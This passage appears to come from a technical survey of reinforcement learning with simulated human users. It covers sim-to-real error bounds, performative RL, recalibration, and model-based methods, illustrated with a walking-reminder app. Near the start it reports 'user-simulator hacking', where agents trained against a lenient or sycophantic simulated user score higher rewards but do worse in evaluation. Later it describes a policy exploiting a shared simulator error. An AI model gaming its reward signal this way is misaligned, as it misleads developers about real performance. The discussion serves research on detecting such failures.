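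With chat assistants, one source of such errors is sycophancy, in which a language model playing the user agrees too readily. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it, but the simulated user accepts it and praises the assistant. A check against logs from the previous assistant could easily miss this leniency if that assistant seldom proposed such bad edits.

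*LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks for AI agents, calls this "user-simulator hacking". The researchers trained agents with the same language model playing the user at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much its replies vary. The agent trained with the less varied user earned higher rewards and improved faster during training, but it did worse in an evaluation across different models. A developer who saw only the training rewards would have picked the wrong agent. The evaluation used models rather than people, so it doesn't show how much real users would lose.

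The lemma does extend to an optimised policy, at a price. Call the best policy with real people π* and the best policy in the simulator π̂. In the simulator, π̂ scores at least as high as π*. If it does worse in reality, the simulator must have underrated π*, overrated π̂, or both. Lobel and Parr use this to show that

J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≤ |error(π*)| + |error(π̂)|

For the four reminder policies compared earlier, the loss is 0.175 + 0.05 = 0.225 a day, within the limit of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. A simulator therefore has to be accurate for the policy it recommends and for the best policy, and the logged data may not cover either one.

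*Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple limit on the loss when the simulator's error is small in every state and for every action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over H steps is at most 2H²ε, where ε is the share of probability that the simulator misplaces. If ε is 2.5% (δ = 0.05), the limit over 10 steps is 5 out of a possible 10. Over 20 steps, it is 20 out of a possible 20, so it guarantees nothing.

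Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested whether policies trained in a simulator worked on a real robot arm that had to push a puck. The policy that solved the task in simulation failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator only to learn varied ways of exploring, collected data with the real robot and trained a policy on that data. This policy succeeded in all six trials. Exploring is less risky with a puck than with people, however. A later section covers another approach, which stays in the simulator but penalises policies for relying on uncertain predictions.

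### When errors do less harm

The lemma gives a worst case, and many errors about people do little or no damage. Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning give the lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound. The equation weights each error in the next state by its effect on expected future return. If a simulated student writes "makes sense" where a real one would write "got it", δ can be as high as 2 without affecting the return.

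This also makes the example value of 0.05 harder to achieve than it sounds. Two people rarely phrase a reply identically, so a δ computed over exact messages would probably be close to its maximum at every turn. An error of 0.05 is plausible only for broad categories of reply, such as accepting, rejecting or leaving.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Under the old reminder policy, the simulator underrated reminders to fresh users by 0.08 on 16% of days and overrated reminders to tired users by 0.32 on 4% of days. Each error averages 0.0128 a day, so the simulator predicted that policy's reward exactly. Under daily reminders, no errors cancel after the first day, but the gap between predicted and actual reward grows only in proportion to the number of days. This is because the app sends its reminder whether or not the user walked, so a wrong prediction about today's walk doesn't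 cause further errors tomorrow.

Quadratic growth also requires rewards before the final step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses tasks with a single reward at the end, between 0 and 1. In these tasks, the error from wrong transitions grows at most linearly with the horizon and can't exceed 1. This matters for Wang and colleagues' experiments, in which the assistant gets one score at the end of the conversation. If δ is 0.05 over seven rounds, the gap can reach 0.35 × R_max, compared with 1.4 × R_max if every round carried a reward.

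Growth can be even slower under stronger assumptions. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, define the sim-to-real gap as the trained policy's loss relative to the best policy in the real environment. They study linear control systems with random noise and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across a set of simulators. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap grows with the square root of the horizon. But their proof assumes that one of the simulators matches the real system. For the reminder app, at least one simulated user would have to tire as real users do, so adding more simulated users who never tire wouldn't help.

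A simulator can also be useful for comparing policies even if its predicted returns are inaccurate. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which trains a simulated user for mental-health conversations, cites earlier evidence that simulated and real failure rates correlate strongly across policies. It warns that developers must check a simulated user's fidelity when an assistant behaves in unfamiliar ways. A strong correlation among existing assistants is good evidence for choosing between them, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that has since learned, over thousands of training conversations, what that simulated user rewards.

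## What happens when people adapt and the simulator is refitted?

Developers who find that their simulator mispredicts people's behavior can refit it on data from the deployed policy and train a new policy. But the refitted simulator describes how people responded to the old policy, and they may respond differently to the new one.

### Lucas's critique

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they used statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons were invalid, however well the models forecast. The models consisted of equations for how households and firms behave, fitted to past data. But people decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly according to what they expect to happen. A change of policy changes what they should expect, so the equations that describe their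 behavior change too.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know how much prices have risen in general. If their price is higher than expected, they attribute part of the rise to demand for their product and produce more. Suppose output rises by half a percent for every point of inflation above what sellers expect, and they have come to expect 2%. Years with 4% inflation will then have output 1% above trend. If inflation stayed at 4%, sellers would come to expect it, and output would return to trend. An economist extrapolating from the earlier data might wrongly predict that output would stay 1% above trend.

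Lucas didn't think refitting solved this. Forecasters already re-estimated their equations often and corrected them for recent errors, and he agreed that this produced good short-term forecasts. But a model that tracks the economy under the current policy gives no information about the economy under a different one. The reminder simulator that leaves out tiredness has the same weakness.

His alternative was to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. He thought this was feasible only for rules that people know and understand. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people find out gradually and nobody can predict how they will respond. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, an early attempt to put his point into practice, simulates different rates of money growth in two existing models while letting people's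 expectations adjust to each policy.

Lucas relied on the strong assumption that people make the best decisions they can given their expectations. The problem arises in simulators under a much weaker assumption. If users of the reminder app get tired of reminders, a success rate measured at one reminder frequency will be wrong at another, even if the users expect nothing.

### Stable and optimal policies

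Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) formalize the idea in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition and reward functions but the same states and actions. They assume only that a small change in the policy leads to a limited change in the environment. Unlike Lucas, they don't assume that people pursue any goal.

Let V(π, π′) be the return of policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. A developer who deploys π and waits for people to adapt gets V(π, π). This allows two definitions of a good policy:

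- A policy is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest V(π, π) of all policies.
- A policy π is *performatively stable* if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every other policy π′.

A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, so a developer who refits the simulator and retrains has no reason to replace it. But retraining compares policies only in that environment and ignores how the environment would change under a different policy. A stable policy can therefore be much worse than the optimal policy, which is the one that performs best after people adapt to it.

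Mandal and colleagues show this with a single state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, and action b otherwise, the rewards are

r(a) = 1/2 − εθ

r(b) = 1/2 + εθ

where ε is a positive number below 1/4. As an illustration, suppose b is playing a familiar song and a is playing an unfamiliar one. Unfamiliar songs make the familiar ones more enjoyable, but they become less interesting themselves the more the service plays them. Whenever θ is above 0, familiar songs earn more, so retraining leads to a service that plays nothing else. At θ = 0 both actions earn 1/2 and the policy is stable. The average reward for any θ is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it is 1/2 + ε/8. A service that plays unfamiliar songs a quarter of the time does better, but its own data will always suggest dropping them.

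What the designer includes in the state can determine whether an environment counts as policy-dependent. In the reminder example, a reminder's success rate changes with the policy only if the state leaves out tiredness. Including tiredness makes the problem an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The framework is most useful when designers can't observe or don't know the variable that drives people's response.

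### Refitting the reminder app

If the reminder app sends reminders at random on a fraction p of days, each one succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.4p and earns 0.35 − 0.4p after its cost. A developer refits the simulator, which still doesn't model tiredness, and trains a new policy in it. We assume for now that the developer can always learn the current success rate, even when the app sends hardly any reminders.

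The old app's log leads to daily reminders, as before, and each one earns −0.05. The developer refits the simulator, which treats this value as fixed, so the best policy is now to send no reminders. The users then recover, so a reminder would earn 0.35, and the next policy is to send one every day again. The policy alternates between daily reminders and none for as long as the refitting continues.

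The only stable reminder frequency is p = 0.875. At that frequency, a reminder succeeds 15% of the time, which is just enough to offset its cost, so every frequency scores equally well in the refitted simulator and the app earns nothing. Retraining wouldn't normally find this policy, since refitting at any lower frequency leads to daily reminders and refitting at any higher one leads to none.

Each extra reminder makes the others less effective, so the real reward is p × (0.35 − 0.4p), which is highest at a frequency of p = 0.4375.

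| How the developer chooses the policy | Share of days with a reminder | Real reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under refitting | 0.875 | 0 |
| Stable under refitting with a penalty of 0.25p² | 0.389 | 0.076 |
| Optimal among random policies | 0.4375 | 0.077 |
| Optimal with tiredness in the state | 0.5 (every other day) | 0.175 |

No policy that sends reminders at random earns more than 0.077, because some reminders always reach tired users. Retraining can at best find a good frequency. Doubling the reward requires a model that includes tiredness.

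### Why a penalty makes retraining converge

The swings occur because a small change in the estimated reward can switch the best policy from "always" to "never". Mandal and colleagues prevent this with *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme policies during training. The best policy then shifts gradually as the estimates change. If each shift is smaller than the one before, the policies settle.

With a penalty of 0.25p², the developer chooses the new frequency p′ that maximises

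p′ × (0.35 − 0.4p) − 0.25p′²

The solution is p′ = 0.7 − 0.8p. Starting from 0.2, the frequencies are 0.54, 0.268, 0.486, 0.311 and so on. They still overshoot 0.389, but each is 20% closer to it than the last, and after ten rounds the app is within about 0.02 of it.

The app settles only if the penalty's coefficient is above 0.2. With a penalty of 0.1p², it still ends up swinging between always and never. With a penalty of p², it settles quickly, but at a frequency of 0.146 and a reward of only 0.043.

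The 0.25p² penalty gets so close to the optimum partly by luck. The refitted simulator leaves out the fact that extra reminders make the others less effective. The penalty, for unrelated reasons, discourages extra reminders by about as much as that effect would. If people responded better the more often they heard from the app, the same penalty would move the policy away from the optimum.

Mandal and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong penalty always makes retraining converge in their setting, which has a finite number of states and actions. Their penalty is based on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. It is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these discounted frequencies. Retraining converges if

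λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and the transition probabilities respond to the policy.

The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. The reminder app without tiredness has a single state, so ε_p is 0, and with γ = 0.9 its ε_r is about 0.028. The formula requires a λ of about 6,800, although any value above 0.02 would be enough. At 6,800, the data have almost no effect on the app's policy, and it sends reminders on half of all days because the penalty pushes the policy towards an even split between the two actions.

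Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of one that is stable or optimal without the penalty. Both bounds shrink towards zero as people's response to the policy weakens, so the guarantee is less informative when people respond strongly.

One experiment tested retraining in a small grid world where one program steers and others, the followers, can overrule it at a cost. The followers react to the steering policy, and a setting controls how abruptly they do so. Retraining failed to converge when they reacted very abruptly. When they reacted more smoothly, it converged only if the penalty was strong enough. The experiment supports the theory, but because all the followers were simulated, it doesn't show how abruptly people react.

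Real applications usually have too many states to list. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the result to environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a limited number of known features. Their motivating examples are a news recommender that affects people's preferences and traffic predictions that affect which routes drivers take. Their theorem requires a strong penalty, and it also requires the response of the transitions to the policy to be below a fixed limit, which a developer can't adjust.

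### When people adjust gradually

The framework so far assumes that the environment has fully adapted by the time the developer refits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each round's environment depend on both the previous round's environment and the deployed policy. Its example is an online platform whose users change their habits gradually after each update.

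Gradual adjustment can make a bad policy look good for a while. Suppose tiredness in the reminder example built up over weeks, so that the success rate moved halfway towards its long-run value each week. After the switch from 20% to daily reminders, it would fall from 0.42 to 0.26 in the first week, 0.18 in the second and 0.14 in the third. A developer who refitted after one week would find that each reminder still had a net benefit of 0.11, and would keep sending them daily. The reminders would not become a net loss until the third week, when the success rate fell below the break-even point of 15%.

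Rank and colleagues compare three ways to retrain. The developer can retrain after every round, or leave each policy in place for several rounds so that people have time to adapt. The third method, which the paper introduces, also leaves the policy in place but trains on the data from several rounds together. It needs fewer samples per round, which helps most when the environment changes slowly. In the paper's simulations, it converged much faster than the other two.

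Their theory assumes that if a policy stays in place long enough, the environment ends up the same whatever came before. This is plausible for users who tire and recover, but it fails for users who delete the app, because a better policy later doesn't bring them back.

### Looking for the optimum instead

All these methods look for stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, try to find the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm compares the returns of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, to estimate how the return changes when both the policy and people's response to it change. It then moves the policy in the direction that improves the return.

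In the reminder example, the app would earn 0.0735 a day at a frequency of 0.35 and 0.076 at 0.40, so a developer comparing the two should raise the frequency. It would earn 0.0765 at 0.45 and 0.075 at 0.50, so a developer comparing those should lower it. Repeating these comparisons moves the frequency towards 0.4375, and the developer doesn't need to know that users get tired of reminders.

Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. They describe this as the first such result. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to the policy, every state to occur with some minimum frequency, and the regulariser to be strong relative to people's response. The regulariser adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. "Optimal" refers to the return including this bonus, and the optimal policy without it may be different.

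The larger obstacle with people is probably the amount of data required. The difference between 0.0735 and 0.076 is tiny compared with the day-to-day variation in whether someone walks. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need roughly 120,000 days of use at each frequency. The whole Oralytics trial of toothbrushing prompts could yield less than a twentieth of that. Comparing frequencies that are further apart would require less data but would locate the optimum less precisely. The developer also has to wait for people to adapt to each policy before measuring its return.

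### What passive recalibration misses

The swings in the reminder example relied on the developer always knowing the current success rate. In practice, the data usually come from the deployed policy. *Passive recalibration* means refitting a simulator only on the outcomes of the actions this policy takes.

With passive recalibration, the reminder app stops sending reminders permanently instead of swinging back and forth. It sends daily reminders at first, but only 10% succeed, so it stops. From then on, its log contains no reminders, so the estimated success rate stays at 10% however often the developer refits the simulator. A reminder sent after a day of rest would succeed half the time, but the app never sends one. When Mandal and colleagues extend their theorem to limited data, they rule out this situation by assuming that the deployed policy already takes, at least occasionally, the actions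 that the best policy for the changed environment would take.

Pooling old and new data causes a different problem. Suppose the developer adds the results of daily reminders to the original log, in which 84 of 200 reminders succeeded. The pooled success rate falls below 15% only after another 1,080 days of daily reminders. Until then, daily reminders still score best in the refitted simulator, even though they lose 0.05 a day.

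In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) analyse both problems. They consider an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines, with a policy from a simulator fitted to historical data. A hidden variable such as demand then shifts. If a shop sells out of everything it ordered, the operator can't tell from its data whether a larger order would have sold too. The researchers call it *lock-in* when an action that no unit tries keeps its old estimate even after its true value has changed. This happens when the operator fits a separate estimate for each action in each state.

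They prove that the loss from lock-in can grow with the square of time. In their example, the policy always takes action A, whose reward never changes. Action B starts out worse, but its reward rises by D every time the policy takes A. At time T₀ the two are equal. A policy that switches to B at a later time t gains D × (t − T₀) in every remaining period. Switching halfway between T₀ and the end is best, because B stops improving once the policy switches. If the last period is T, passive recalibration therefore loses at least

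D × ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

compared with this policy. If D is 0.01 and T₀ is 50, the loss is about 25 by period 150 and about 101 by period 250. Refitting more often makes no difference, because the data on A never change.

The shift need not come from people's responses to the policy. In this proof, the policy's actions cause it, much as weeks of silence might make a reminder more effective. In the paper's simulations, demand shifts for reasons unrelated to the operator's orders. The argument about missing data applies in both cases, but a shift caused by people's responses can start again as soon as the operator changes the policy.

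Passive recalibration sometimes works. Suppose each vending machine has low, medium or high demand, and the operator knows how each order size would sell at each level. Sales from current orders may then show how common each level is, and the operator can use this to calculate the value of an order that nobody has placed. This doesn't work if, for example, medium and high demand both sell out the current order, because the sales are then identical. But the operator may not need to distinguish the two levels if the same order is best for both.

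### When an experiment is worth its cost

The alternative to passive recalibration is to try actions the current policy doesn't recommend. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In *exploration*, the algorithm can try other actions on any unit at any time, based on the data so far. In an *experiment*, the operator chooses a sample of units and a period in advance, and assigns the actions at random. The simulator predicts the experiment's cost, and the operator sets a limit on this predicted cost.

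An experiment can be worthwhile if the data from the current policy don't determine which action is now best, or if they do but people's behavior is still shifting and the refitted model lags behind. Otherwise the experiment only costs money. If the simulator is still correct, nothing can improve on its policy, so any check costs money. Suppose an operator wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects a real change at least 80% of the time. If the change could only affect untried actions, and each trial of one costs at least c when nothing has changed, the test will cost at least 0.75c on average when nothing has changed. Noisy outcomes would require many more trials.

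Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day, the operator chose one of six order sizes for each machine. All gains are relative to keeping the simulator's original policy without refitting it.

When unsold stock cost little, the original policy already filled the machines almost completely, so no strategy gained more than about 3%. When unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted in only two zones, passive recalibration did best. Even if the shift was a rise in demand that current sales didn't show, it gained 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed of change, because it used the known relationship between demand and sales rather than a separate estimate for each order.

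Experiments did best when unsold stock was expensive and demand also shifted in the other seven zones. With the rise in the two original zones again hidden from current sales, the median gains across five speeds of change were:

| Strategy | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 72% |
| Passive recalibration | 51% |
| Thompson sampling (exploration) | 50% |
| Upper confidence bound (exploration) | 35% |

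Thompson sampling acts on a randomly drawn version of the model, and the upper-confidence-bound method favours actions with little data. The advantage of experiments over passive recalibration depended heavily on the speed of the shift. It was largest, at 21%, when half the shift took about 23 days, but no more than 5% at three of the five speeds. Thompson sampling had the highest value at the two slowest speeds.

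Exploration worked poorly when nothing had changed. When mistakes carried large penalties, the upper-confidence-bound method ended up 16% to 30% below the original policy, and Thompson sampling ended up 87% to 96% below it. The experiments did only about 2% worse than passive recalibration at most speeds, close to what the simulator had predicted. The two exploring strategies ran with one setting each, so better-tuned versions might lose less.

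The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for estimating its cost, but not for choosing which experiment to run. Where experiments helped most, picking them at random worked about as well as picking those with the highest predicted gain. This is plausible, since the predictions come from the model that the experiment is supposed to correct.

Parikh and colleagues used no real data, and their vending machines don't affect one another or react to being part of an experiment. In an app with human users, what an experiment varies matters as much as whether one is run. Suppose the reminder app has stopped sending reminders and now tests one on a random 1% of days. Nearly all the test reminders reach fresh users, and about half succeed. The test ends the lock-in, but the refitted simulator again recommends daily reminders, and the swings resume. The test correctly measured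 how well a reminder works on people who rarely get one. To find a good policy without modelling tiredness, the developer would have to assign groups of users to different reminder schedules and keep each group on its schedule until its users had adapted.

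## How does model-based reinforcement learning cope with a wrong model of people?

Testing reminder schedules on separate groups of users is slow, and there are far more possible schedules than groups. Model-based reinforcement learning needs fewer trials because it predicts how untested schedules would work. Most model-based methods repeat four steps:

1. Collect data by running the current policy among real users.
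2. Fit a model of the transition function to the data so far.
3. Plan, by searching for a policy that earns a high return in the model.
4. Act on the new policy, which produces the next round of data.

Planning is the risky step because it favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Researchers have developed several remedies, mostly for robots. If the model is wrong about people, a remedy might *represent* the missing response so that the model predicts it, only *detect* that something is missing, or only *tolerate* the error by keeping the policy from doing much damage.

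### Short rollouts from real states

A *rollout* is a run of imagined steps in the model. Errors can accumulate over a long rollout, as the simulation lemma shows, so Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) keep rollouts short in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), picks recorded states at random, simulates the current policy for k steps from each, and trains the policy on the imagined steps with a model-free method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches MBPO in 2026. In the practical versions it describes, imagined transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model has proved reliable, but some real ones are still used to limit the model's bias.

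A policy trained on short rollouts still takes long-term effects into account, because the model-free method estimates how much future reward each state is worth and updates that estimate with every imagined step. If tired users walk less the next week, the estimated value of the tired state falls, so a one-day rollout that ends in that state scores lower. This works only if the model includes a tired state.

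The best rollout length depends on two quantities. One, ε_π, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the policy that collected the data. The other, ε_m, is the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step under the new policy. Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real return can fall below the return estimated from rollouts. For a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 2 × r_max (twice the largest reward) times

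100 × 0.9^k × ε_π + 10 × k × ε_m

Longer rollouts shrink the first term because more of the experience comes from the new policy, but they increase the second because more of the experience comes from the model. If ε_m is half of ε_π, the sum is smallest at seven steps. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the sum is smallest at zero steps, which means not using the model.

But ε_m is the model's error under a policy that has not run yet, and the developer can measure the error only under the old policy. Without an estimate of how the error grows as the policy changes, the bound is always tightest at zero steps. Janner and colleagues therefore measured this growth and found it was slower when the model had more training data.

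This finding doesn't carry over to a model that lacks a variable. More data from the old reminder app would only make the estimate of its 42% success rate more precise, while the rate under daily reminders would still be 10%. Shortening the rollouts doesn't help either, because even on the first day the model overestimates how well a reminder works on a tired user.

Short rollouts can also miss a slow response that the model includes. In the simulator of Karine and colleagues, habituation h rises by 0.05 with each message and shrinks by a tenth without one. If the old policy sends messages at random on 20% of occasions, h averages 0.125. A five-step rollout from there can reach 0.375 at most, whereas a policy that always sends a message would push h to 1. The rollouts therefore include hardly any fully habituated users. MBPO corrects this in the next round of its loop, when rollouts start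 from higher values of h, but only after the new policy has raised h among real users.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A developer who works offline can't collect more data to correct the model, so the method has to avoid situations the model predicts poorly from the start. The usual tool is an *ensemble*, a set of models fitted to the same log with different random starting values or different random samples of the data. Their predictions are similar where the log has plenty of examples and tend to differ where it has few. MBPO already uses an ensemble and picks one of its models at random for each imagined step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's mistakes.

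Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, go further and subtract a penalty from the reward during planning:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how much the estimate counts. The theory requires u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere. If it is, and λ is large enough, no policy's penalised return in the model exceeds its real return. Planning then maximises a return that the policy can be expected to reach in reality. Yu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

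J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ × U(π), for every policy π

where U(π) is the total estimated error along the path that π takes in the model, with later steps counting for less. U should be small for the old policy, because the model learned from its data. The new policy should therefore be at least nearly as good as the old one.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard cut-off instead. It measures the largest distance between any two members' predictions:

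disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the algorithm treats the action in that state as unknown. Any rollout that takes it moves to a state called HALT and receives a large negative reward, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

Such penalties can work very well for simulated robots. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the log came from a simulated "ant" running straight ahead, and the policy had to make it run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO reached an average return of 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO without the penalty. MOPO did less well on logs from a single half-trained policy. On one such log, from a simulated walker, it scored 17.8, while a model-free method scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these logs vary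 too little. This is a concern for apps, whose logs also often come from a single policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a version of MOPO's penalty with a learned model on real robots.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose the developer of the reminder app fits five models to random resamples of the old log, and none of the models has a variable for tiredness. With 200 reminders in the log, each model's estimate of the success rate typically differs from 0.42 by about 0.035 by chance, so the highest and lowest of the five estimates are about 0.08 apart. For a tired user, however, all five estimates are wrong by roughly 0.32.

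A longer log makes the models agree more closely without making them any more accurate about tired users:

| Days in the log | Reminders | Typical gap between highest and lowest estimate | Error for tired users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

With the 1,000-day log, a penalty equal to this gap reduces a reminder's estimated reward from 0.27 to 0.19, and daily reminders still look best. MOReL would also treat reminders as known, unless its threshold were below 0.08. Disagreement measures how much a prediction depends on the sample of data each model received, not how much it would change if the models had another input.

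In practice, Yu and colleagues base the penalty on predicted spread, not on disagreement between models. Each member of their ensemble predicts an average outcome and a spread around it, and the penalty uses the largest spread. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. With people, much of the spread is ordinary unpredictability. A reminder that succeeds 42% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.49, while a day without a reminder can't produce a prompted walk and has a standard deviation of 0. With λ above about 0.55, the app would never send a reminder, and with a lower λ it would send one every day. Sending none is the better of the two, since it earns 0 instead of −0.05. But no value of λ leads to reminders every other day, because the penalty is the same for fresh and tired users.

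Shared mistakes also appeared in simulators fitted to a ride-hailing company's data. In *Sim2Rec*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for DiDi that offers each driver a daily task with a bonus. They fitted 15 simulators of drivers with different random seeds and data from different cities, and penalised the policy where the simulators disagreed. They then varied the bonus in the simulators. For some groups of drivers, higher bonuses led to fewer predicted orders, and the patterns were similar across simulators. One such group contained the same 15% of drivers every time.

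A policy trained with the disagreement penalty exploited this error by cutting bonuses. In a simulator that Chen and colleagues had held out of training, it appeared to increase orders by 8.1% and reduce costs by 10.0%, close to the 8.2% and 11.1% in the training simulators. The held-out simulator had the same error, so testing in it did not reveal the error either.

The penalty did help with errors that the simulators didn't share. When Chen and colleagues removed it, along with related limits on the rollouts, the gain in orders was 2.3% in the training simulators but 1.3% in the held-out one.

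They used knowledge from outside the data to correct the shared error. They removed drivers whose predicted orders did not rise with the bonus in all the simulators. They also ended a rollout, with a large penalty, whenever the policy chose an action outside the range the driver had experienced in the previous 14 days. The gain in the held-out simulator then dropped to a more believable 2.0%.

It is reasonable to assume that larger bonuses bring in more work, but in the reminder app, more reminders do not always bring more walks. Daily reminders prompt 0.1 walks a day, while reminders every other day prompt 0.25. A developer who enforced the assumption that more reminders bring more walks would discard the simulated users who tire of reminders.

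An ensemble could be a better detector if its members used different state variables. If one of the five models included yesterday's reminder, it would predict a 10% success rate for a second reminder in a row, while the others would still predict about 42%. The disagreement would be 0.32 instead of 0.08. But the developer would first have to think of yesterday's reminder as a possible cause, and could then include it in all five models.

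### Training across many simulated users

In *domain randomisation*, the policy trains in many simulators with different settings, in the hope that it will also work in reality. The simulators might vary the amount of friction for a robot, or how users respond for an app.

The simplest version learns one policy that does well on average. A more flexible version infers what kind of user it is dealing with and adapts. Sim2Rec uses a recurrent network, which updates a running summary z at each step:

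z_t = φ(s_t, a_{t−1}, z_{t−1})

The policy then chooses an action based on s_t and z_t. Sim2Rec also gives the network a summary of how all the drivers in a city are behaving, so it needs less history from each driver.

This can represent tiredness if some of the simulated users tire. In the earlier mix, half the users tire and the other half respond to every reminder with probability 0.5. If a user doesn't respond to five reminders, each sent the day after another reminder, the odds are about 19 to 1 that the user tires. The policy can then switch that user to reminders every other day and keep reminding the tireless users daily.

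If the simulated users have success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 but none of them tires, the expected reward from every reminder in the simulator exceeds the 0.15 penalty for sending it, so the policy sends reminders daily whatever it infers about the user. If the range extends down to 0, the policy may treat a tired user as someone who simply doesn't respond, and stop. Stopping limits the damage, but nothing in training teaches the policy to try again after a day of rest. Wagenmaker and colleagues similarly consider domain randomisation unlikely to succeed when no setting of the simulator matches the real system.

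Chen and colleagues tested Sim2Rec in an artificial environment in which clickbait increases engagement now but lowers satisfaction, which reduces engagement later. They varied how much engagement clickbait produces and excluded values close to the target user's from training. Sim2Rec still came close to the best possible return. However, satisfaction followed the same kind of rule for all the simulated users and the target user, so the result shows that the policy can adapt when the strength of the response is new, but does not show whether it can adapt when the kind of response is new.

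The DiDi experiments also show the value of training in varied simulators. A policy trained in a single simulator scored 0.450, 0.241 and 0.027 in three held-out simulators, while Sim2Rec scored between 0.470 and 0.483. In a seven-day test with real drivers, Sim2Rec improved the reward by 6.9% over the company's previous human-made policy. A policy trained in the same simulators as Sim2Rec but unable to infer driver types improved it by only 0.1%.

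This suggests that adapting to individual drivers helped. But seven days is too short to reveal slow changes in how drivers respond to the bonuses. Chen and colleagues also assume that drivers don't affect one another. If drivers in the test competed for passengers with drivers outside it, they may have taken some of their extra orders from those drivers.

### Models with memory

A developer can also let the model learn what to remember, instead of listing types of user in advance. A *recurrent* model keeps a hidden state m and updates it from each new observation and action:

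m_t = f(m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The model predicts what happens next from the hidden state m_t and the next action. During training, the algorithm adjusts f to make these predictions more accurate. If yesterday's reminder helps predict whether the person walks today, the hidden state should come to include that information, even if the developer never thought to model tiredness.

The old reminder log has enough data to show the effect of consecutive reminders, because on 4% of its days one reminder follows another. The success rate on those days was 40 percentage points lower than for fresh users. This difference is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A model that learns this difference will recommend reminders every other day.

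Memory doesn't help with responses that never occur in the log. Suppose users who get reminders ten days in a row delete the app. If the old app sent reminders at random on 20% of days, the chance of a reminder on every day of a given ten-day stretch would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A year of data from 10,000 users would probably contain no such stretch. If the app had sent reminders on half of days, the chance would be about one in a thousand. How the old policy chose its actions therefore matters more here than the size of the model.

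Combining memory with an ensemble can help with such rare histories. Five recurrent models trained without examples of ten reminders in a row may predict different responses to them, so a penalty for disagreement would discourage the policy from sending that many. But the models may also agree on a wrong prediction, because similar networks may extrapolate in the same way.

A model with memory can also learn a false effect of past actions if the old policy didn't choose its actions at random. Suppose the old app sent a second reminder only to people who had been too busy to walk the day before. Many would still be busy, so these reminders would often fail even if nobody got tired of them. The model would then predict that repeated reminders fail, and the planner would space them out unnecessarily. In the reminder example, the old app avoided this problem by choosing its reminder days at random.

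### Fitting the model to decisions instead of predictions

Models usually learn to minimise average prediction error, but a low average can hide the few errors that affect decisions. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy learns to reach repeatedly. Conversely, a simulator that omits the static on a background television predicts the scene poorly but can predict every policy's return perfectly.

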